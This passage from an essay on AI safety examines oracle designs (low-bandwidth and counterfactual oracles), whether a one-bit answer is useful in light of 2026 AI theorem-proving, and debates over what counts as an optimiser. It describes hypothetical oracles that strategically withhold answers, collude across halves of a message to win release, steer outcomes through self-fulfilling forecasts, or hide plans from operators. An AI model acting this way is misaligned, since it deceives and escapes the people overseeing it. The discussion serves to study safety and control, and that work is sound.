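In the third arrangement, the correct answers determine the whole path, so the AI can choose only where it stops. It can stop before any of the 100 questions or finish them all, which gives it 101 possibilities. The last arrangement reduces the choice to a single bit, but even an honest AI that answers each question with 99% reliability would complete the set only 37% of the time.

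The proposal treats strategic withholding as a potentially fatal problem. One suggested remedy is to commit in advance to which question follows each response, though this might make it much harder to get anything useful done. The other is to run different AIs on different problems and stop using any that seem to be holding back.

Using several oracles can also create new risks. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that 5 bits is the longest message anyone can be confident is safe, but that a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each. Each could send only 32 different messages, but together they could send 1,024, some of which might be dangerous. If people can't check one half of a message without the other, both oracles would gain from sending half of a message that gets them released.

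Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore check the first oracle's half, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. They also say that each oracle should care only about the reward for its next answer, because otherwise a single oracle could spread a dangerous message across many safe-looking answers. Having only one oracle may be unrealistic anyway. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) observes that the ability to build one is evidence that others could exist.

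### Removing the reward for steering

A yes-or-no answer can also do harm by making itself true. Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a healthy bank will fail this month, and publishes the answer. If the oracle answers no, the bank survives, but if it answers yes, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either answer would be correct, so a reward for accuracy would not favour one over the other.

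Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions where its answer doesn't change which answer is best. For other questions, they propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which works as follows:

1. Someone asks for a forecast, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer so that nobody ever reads it. An automatic process waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
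3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read it. It has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers.

A test of this used a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the profit became 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

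Avoiding steering means tolerating the error on published forecasts. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would score best by forecasting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its forecast would be perfect, but only because it had raised the company's profit by 75%. When a forecast is a warning, people may even want it to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks usually hopes to prevent them.

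Kenton and colleagues' causal test can help distinguish an oracle that only reports from one that steers people. Suppose people convince an oracle that they will do the opposite of what it recommends. An oracle that only reports which plan is better should give the same answer as before, while one steering people towards plan B should now recommend A. A counterfactual oracle that works as intended shouldn't change its answer, because its reward doesn't depend on how readers respond. It may still search for the most accurate forecast, so it can be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition without steering anyone.

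### Is a proof checker's answer useless?

When Bob calls the provability oracle useless, Alice replies that it could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. He accepts that parts of mathematics might be decades ahead if people had always had such a machine, but he thinks his own field of AI alignment would be ahead by a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems. If the AI suggested theorems as well, it would have a rich output again and could hide something dangerous in its suggestions.

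In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems on a scale relevant to this argument. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the manuscripts come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

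These systems output whole proofs rather than single bits, so they test the provability oracle only if we imagine discarding the text. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If people had seen only the output of Alice's checker, they would have received a list of those theorems with a 1 beside each, without the proofs.

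Such a list would have had one advantage over the real release, because a working checker would have printed 0 for any proof with a sign error that broke the argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

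The list would also have left out most of what mathematicians want from a proof, because nobody can learn from a 1 why a theorem is true. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a letter about AI companies' rush to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding.

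However, a full proof may not teach people much either. The same model had already produced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One thought it could still advance the field after serious rewriting, which would be impossible if thermite had destroyed the text.

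A successful check also doesn't guarantee that the original text was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², a product that equals −1 at x = 0. When they asked the chatbot to put this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the argument they had supplied.

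They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Alice's design avoids this problem because it discards the text, but people still have to make sure the formal theorem matches what they meant.

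On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. It gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so for a few weeks mathematicians had something close to a one-bit answer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians' complaints that this secrecy could lead to errors and an illusion of progress.

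The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof. The physicist Edward Witten called the result a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. The committee later released the text, and a critic disputed some people's claim that the result solved half of the official prize problem in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. People can still disagree about what a correct 1 means, though less so if they agree on the exact theorem beforehand.

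A single bit is more useful when it overturns something people rely on. On 26 October, along with the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and it had implications for fields from computational biology to database management. If a checker had output only a 1 for "this hypothesis is false", they would have known to stop relying on it, even without the proof. So "useless" is too strong for mathematics and computer science, where there are already many precisely stated questions whose answers would affect other work.

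Bob's complaint is stronger in fields where nobody knows which theorem to ask about, and the 2026 results don't refute it there. They do suggest that AI might help to find the questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the problems in the October release. OpenAI did not respond to a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, an AI could suggest theorems to ask about in Bob's field, but a list of theorems is much more than one bit.

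## How the definitions have been disputed in AI debates

Alice and Bob agreed about what the machine on the Moon would print but disagreed about whether it was safe or useful. In many arguments about optimisers, both people can likewise describe the system accurately and still give different verdicts.

Consider the lobster pot, which has no sensors and a fixed output. One person calls it an optimiser because lobsters reliably end up inside. Another says it can't be one because it doesn't search for anything. They can find out what they disagree about as follows:

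1. Each predicts what would happen in a few tests, such as turning the funnel round. If the predictions differ, they disagree about the facts, and they can run the test.
2. If the predictions match, each says what they are comparing the pot with. One may have in mind a bare patch of seabed, and the other a crate with a hole in it, which would also catch a few lobsters. That is a disagreement about the baseline.
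3. If they agree on the predictions and the baseline but not on the verdict, they are using the word differently. They can drop it and say "gathers lobsters" or "runs a search" instead.

Yudkowsky's best-known debates about optimisation mix these kinds of disagreement, and it takes some work to separate them.

### Money and improbable targets

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that hitting improbable targets is a sign of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people hit such targets. Suppose an heiress and a student each want a famous pianist to play at their birthday party. The heiress pays his fee. The student has no money, but learns that he collects old railway timetables and offers him a rare one. Both get the same unlikely result, so Yudkowsky's measure gives them the same score.

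Dividing the score by the resources used, as Yudkowsky had suggested, would favour the student, but it gives odd results elsewhere. In a lottery with 1,048,576 tickets and one prize, someone who buys 1,024 tickets is 1,024 times as likely to win as someone with one ticket, a gain of 10 bits. Someone who buys every ticket gains 20 bits, which is twice as many for 1,024 times the money. Dividing by money spent therefore rates the smaller buyer as 512 times as intelligent, although both only bought tickets.

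It works better to include the heiress's fortune in the baseline by asking how often other people with as much money would have got the pianist. If nearly all of them would, her success is evidence of little besides her wealth. On this view, Hanson's objection is about what to compare the result with, and both men could be right about what money can do.

The objection matters most for small outputs, because wealth and power can give a tiny output a huge effect. A nod from the owner of a construction company can lead to a bridge three years later, while a passer-by's nod at the same proposal changes nothing. As with the switch between two prepared futures, the company supplies everything beyond the owner's one bit. Even a null output can hit an improbable target. An heir who never touches his inheritance may end up richer than 999 people in 1,000, but he may be average among heirs to the same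 sum.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also had a factual disagreement about how far ability in one field carries over to others. In 2021, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "car design cortex", yet can still design cars. He said that Hanson had expected AI systems to need separate training for each field, and that the language model GPT-3 was evidence against this. If Yudkowsky is right, a system's narrow output is poor evidence that its abilities are narrow.

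### A system that only proposes plans

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about restricted systems in a text chat in September 2021. Ngo thought people might build AI systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to act on that understanding. These systems would solve intellectual problems instead of pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, regardless of the purpose stated in the code comments.

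Ngo then suggested a system that writes plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer. If a superintelligent system designs a molecular machine, a laboratory will make the same thing whether the system sends it the DNA sequence directly or people read the sequence and retype it into an email. Yudkowsky argued that the danger lies in the work, whoever does it. He said that a plan that reliably leads to a difficult result is one of the very few paths to that result, and would be no safer if it came from a malfunctioning time machine with no mind.

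In Ngo's next version, the system plans only for hypothetical situations, so it isn't trying to change its real situation. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous. He doubted that training would produce one, since rewarding a system for good hypothetical plans needn't give it goals that concern only hypothetical cases. He also argued that somebody could make it dangerous by typing in a description of the real world, without changing the system itself.

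The size of the output matters little in this argument. Yudkowsky gave the example of a one-line program that prints a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. The program outputs a high-level plan but is perfectly safe, because no work went into the plan. He worries about a short plan that took a great deal of work to find. Likewise, a coin toss and a program that has modelled a laboratory, its staff and its suppliers can both answer "yes", but only the program did anything that would be dangerous in another setting.

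Part of this dispute is about the word "consequentialist". In his summary of the chat, Ngo reserved it for a system that uses its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its goals, and said that a planner could reason about consequences without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky applied the word to the work of finding the plan. Once they have stated these definitions, they can agree that the planner searches for effective plans but doesn't execute them.

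A factual disagreement remains. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if the planner was designing molecular machines, even 1% of its effort spent working out how to kill its operators would be lethal, unless that was too little to finish the thought. Researchers can investigate how planners divide their effort in weaker systems, though the results might not hold for stronger ones.

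People describe a powerful planner as funnelling history into a few outcomes, but only one history ever happens, so one reader of the chat asked whose possibilities serve as the baseline. They could be an observer's or the planner's own. The choice determines whether a planner with a null output counts as an optimiser. A sealed planner that compares a million plans and prints nothing has narrowed its own list to one, while an observer's list of possible futures for the outside world is about as long as before.

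### Listing plans without an agent

Raymond Arnold tried to restate Yudkowsky's point in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, using a partly fictional conversation with John Wentworth. They imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Nobody is choosing or doing anything yet. Most of the plans that would work involve acquiring a lot of resources, and most ways of doing that conflict with human values, which take many more bits to specify than "acquire resources" does. If an oracle took its plans from this list, people could inspect them first, but they would have to recognise the harmful ones and might have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one.

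Ngo replied by substituting other tasks for "cure cancer", ranging from "win a chess game against a grandmaster" through "solve the Riemann hypothesis" and "found a billion-dollar company" to "take over the galaxy". The argument has the same structure each time, but it is wrong about chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing resources. Anyone who accepts it for cancer therefore has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

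Ngo accepted that a highly agentic system would do most of these tasks better, but asked how agentic the *first* system able to do each task would be. His question exposes an assumption in the dialogue's counting argument, which uses "most plans" to mean most of all possible plans. A trained system doesn't draw evenly from those. If it learned from plans that people wrote, its suggestions would start from a very different distribution. The argument therefore depends on which distribution it uses, and choosing the right one requires evidence about real training.

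Several commenters argued that chess programs are safe because programmers can describe every possible move, so drugging the opponent is never among the options a program evaluates. This protection depends on both a small set of outputs and a lack of information about anything outside the game. A yes/no system with information about the outside world meets only the first condition.

Results in mathematics don't settle the dispute either. OpenAI's unreleased model had proved hundreds of theorems by October 2026, which fits Ngo's expectation that AI could get very good at proofs without taking over the world. But Yudkowsky had conceded in 2021 that a system might prove one theorem somewhat beyond human ability by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns. He was concerned about tasks that require a system to model the real world.

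Another commenter on Arnold's dialogue listed what an oracle could realistically return if someone asked it for a plan powerful enough to protect the world:

- "No plan found."
- A message that it has run out of memory and time.
- A plan that involves running some other reasoning system as events unfold.
- A request for constant observations, to which it will respond with one small and probably incomprehensible action at a time.

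The commenter considered the first two about as useful as a rock. With the third, people still have to make the other reasoning system safe, and with the fourth, the supposed oracle has become a controller. "No plan found" is effectively a null output, and it shows how people can agree on what a system did but disagree about whether it is an optimiser. The oracle may have searched billions of plans before printing it, which would make it an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But it has steered nothing, unless it found a plan and is hiding it.

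The commenter's reason for this list was that reality is too unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. Readers tested this claim with chess, asking whether a perfect book could let a beginner beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. One said that half a page would be enough if its author could predict Carlsen exactly, since the beginner would only need a list of moves. Another replied that Carlsen's moves depend on too many accidents, including his previous games. A list of moves written in advance is a fixed output. It can beat a perfectly predictable player but will fail against most others, so how much a fixed output can achieve depends on its surroundings.

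### Services and shell scripts

Eric Drexler makes a more general case for AI systems that aren't agents. In his proposal, general ability comes from a large collection of AI services rather than a single mind with its own aims. Each service has a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a component, and limited time and computing power. One system can propose designs and another can check them for faults, while people decide what to build. AI research can also be divided into such tasks, so speeding it up wouldn't require handing the whole job to one agent. The proposal has a practical precedent, since engineering firms already divide their work in much this way.

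Drexler's services may search very hard within their tasks, so they can be optimisers in the internal sense without trying to steer the wider world. Some, such as a service that approves or rejects designs, would need only a binary output. The effect of an approval depends on the people and programs that receive it, so an inspector would have to examine the whole arrangement as well as each service.

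*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a story about how little it might take to turn a service into an agent. The service is a text model with excellent intuition but no wants or memory, and it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it prints a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever comes back.

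In the story, the owner doesn't run the program. If the owner had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen annoying orders. Or some of the code it generated might have started to coordinate and improve the rest, until a swarm of programs was pursuing paperclips with great skill. This wouldn't have been the model's goal. It printed the program because it was good at answering questions, and an agent was a good answer to this one. The essay concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, and that agents are merely a readily available tool.

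The scenario is invented, so it shows only that the sequence is conceivable. It also requires the model to output a program of about 350 characters, or some 2,450 bits at seven bits per character, which no single yes/no answer could supply. Limiting a model to "yes" and "no" therefore removes one way for it to produce an agent, but it could still approve such a program if somebody else wrote it and asked whether to run it.

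Drexler and the essay both allow that a system can be extremely capable without having goals. They disagree about whether people would keep such systems apart and refrain from running what the systems print. No definition of "optimiser" could settle that disagreement, because it is about how people and institutions will behave.

### Whether machines want anything

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram questioned whether a machine can have goals at all in a conversation with Yudkowsky on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). They talked for more than four hours and spent about 20 minutes on whether to explain an AI's behaviour by its purposes or by its mechanism. According to one listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram kept returning to what "wanting" means and whether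 the word just projects human qualities onto a machine.

That question has a serious argument behind it, because a complete record of a program's steps accounts for everything it does, and none of those steps is a goal. Many different goals would also fit the same record. In physics, a description by purpose and a description by mechanism can be equally exact. For example, a ray of light that enters water at 45° from the vertical continues at about 32°. We can calculate this angle from a rule about what happens at the surface, or by finding the path that gets the light to its destination soonest. Both methods give the same answer, and nobody concludes from this that light has a goal.

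Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility* is that for many programs, including some very short ones, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. If an AI is like this, its supposed goal may describe its past behaviour without reliably predicting what it will do next.

This argument is strongest for null outputs. A program that prints nothing is consistent with every goal that doesn't require it to print something, so its behaviour gives us no reason to attribute one of those goals to it rather than another. Orseau and colleagues found that a goal and a mechanical rule describe the thermostat about equally well, so its behaviour is little better as evidence of a goal. If there is a fact about the goals of such systems, we have to find it by examining their internals or by running tests that change what the output does.

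*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* criticises a premise it attributes to Wolfram, that a valid theory of how the world works can't have mental terms like "wants" among its basic parts. People rely on theories with such terms all the time. "She wants milk, so she'll go to the shop" is a better forecast than anyone could make from the positions of her atoms. The example shows that a description in terms of wants can be right or wrong, since the forecast fails if she goes to the library instead. It doesn't prove that wanting is more than a way of describing her.

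The listener replied similarly to Wolfram's suggestion that an AI might understand physics in a way that was valid but completely alien to us. The listener said we can still use our own physics to ask whether the AI will kill us. In the same way, we can draw a boundary around whatever is steering the world and ask whether we would like the result, without first deciding what the thing inside "really" wants.

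Some listeners thought the definitions wasted time. One summed up Yudkowsky's complaint as telling someone that the forest is on fire and being asked to define "fire" first. The same listener agreed that terms such as "agency" need defining, but felt that Wolfram went too far. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* also describes the first hour as frustrating, but says that Wolfram later reached a relevant concern, that small accidental quirks in a trained system could cause unwanted behaviour long afterwards. It suggests that the detours may have been necessary to get there. These impressions come from people who mostly shared Yudkowsky's fears, so they are weak evidence about who argued better.

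The comparison with fire is fair up to a point. People can predict whether an AI will kill people, and act on that prediction, without defining "optimiser". But although people recognise a fire when they see one, they disagree about whether bottle caps, livers and thermostats are optimisers. Someone who wants to check source code for optimisers, as Filan does, must first decide what to look for.

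Wolfram and Yudkowsky also had a factual disagreement, which the argument about words could easily hide. By the listener's account, Wolfram accepted that an AI would probably have some goal its makers hadn't intended, but he didn't see why an arbitrary goal should be lethal. He compared possible goals to the possible shapes of mollusc shells, each of which has some place in nature. Yudkowsky expects most goals to be deadly if a sufficiently capable system pursues them. Replacing "goal" with "the outcomes it tends to produce" would not resolve that dispute.

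### Boiling bubbles and two buttons

Filan holds the opposite view to the one behind Wolfram's questions. In a review of his essay on bottle caps, he wrote that the essay expresses a worldview in which agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a definition that would let people tell whether a program has agency without running it.

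A commenter on the essay replied that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who treat things as human, and gave the example of bubbles in a pot of boiling water. The bubbles seem to be born and to travel towards lower pressure, growing as they go and sometimes merging or splitting, until they die at the surface. From the outside, this resembles bacteria moving towards sugar. The commenter argued that things look like agents only as long as we don't understand them, and that nobody feels sorry for the bubbles when the stove is turned off because we know how bubbles work and can make more whenever we like.

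One reply gave a counterexample, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which is used to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average payoff so far, then picks the option with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus for an option picked n times in t choices is √(2 ln t / n).

Suppose there are two buttons, so the output is binary, and the program has made 100 choices:

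| | Times pressed | Average payoff | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Button B | 20 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program presses B next, even though A has done better so far, because it has tried B much less often. Anyone with a calculator can follow every step, and the program still looks like an optimiser, because it compares options by a score that tends to lead it to the better one. So ignorance of how a system works can't be the only reason people call it an optimiser.

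The commenter's own discussion of worms supports the same conclusion. If we understood a worm's biology completely, the commenter wrote, we might decide that its squirming was like a bubble's wobble. But we might instead find a structure in its brain like the one that produces suffering in people. In that case, knowing more would strengthen the comparison with people. The bubbles show that lifelike movement is poor evidence of agency, which is a narrower claim than that agency exists only in the observer's mind.

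Removing button B turns the binary output into a fixed one. The program can run the same code and calculate the same kind of score, but its list of options has one entry, so it always presses A. Most of the mechanism is still there, but the program no longer has a choice to make. People who look for a mechanism and people who look for a choice agree about every line of the code, but disagree about whether "optimiser" should mean a procedure or what the procedure achieves.

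*Agency is not a natural kind*, by SJ, suggests a way out of disputes like this. It compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. For Parfit, whether someone is still the same person is a question about other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time. SJ thinks questions about a system's agency are similarly questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them. "Agent" is a useful summary of those facts when applied to people, but it may mislead us about AI. One reader objected that agency is as useful a concept as many others in biology, and that SJ hadn't said what standard a natural kind must meet. SJ accepted that the boundaries of "natural kind" depend partly on our interests too.

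SJ also gives a reason to be careful even with helpful descriptions. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the one-molecule engine, reportedly told workers on the atomic bomb project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This made them more careful and had no effect on the uranium. A language model, however, may learn from text that describes AI systems as relentless pursuers of goals, so the description could help make itself true.

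### Degrees of what?

*What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* is a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether there is an accepted threshold or whether the distinction depends on the observer. The answer given is that defining the distinction precisely is still an open research question, but that systems can be ranked by roughly Flint's test of varied starting conditions and obstacles. AlphaGo always plays to win at Go, whereas a language model with only basic training on text is less of an optimiser, because a different prompt can make it do something completely different. The questioner concluded that the distinction was starting to look like a question of degree.

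This measure handles binary outputs well, since it can rank a thermostat above a stuck heater and below a person who adjusts the heating by hand. It can also give a system with a fixed output a score above zero, as long as the system's surroundings converge. But people still have to decide what counts as a starting condition. The prompt might be one, in which case the language model converges badly. Or the prompt might set the target, as a thermostat's dial does. A model that pursued whatever goal its prompt gave it, and got round obstacles, would then rank high.

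People who agree that optimisation comes in degrees can also have different scales in mind. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reviews kinds and levels of agency, which it describes as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Flint's computer running gradient descent has almost none of that capacity if it is sealed, but it ranks high on the scale in the LessWrong discussion. Connecting a printer would increase the computer's agency without changing its position on the LessWrong scale.
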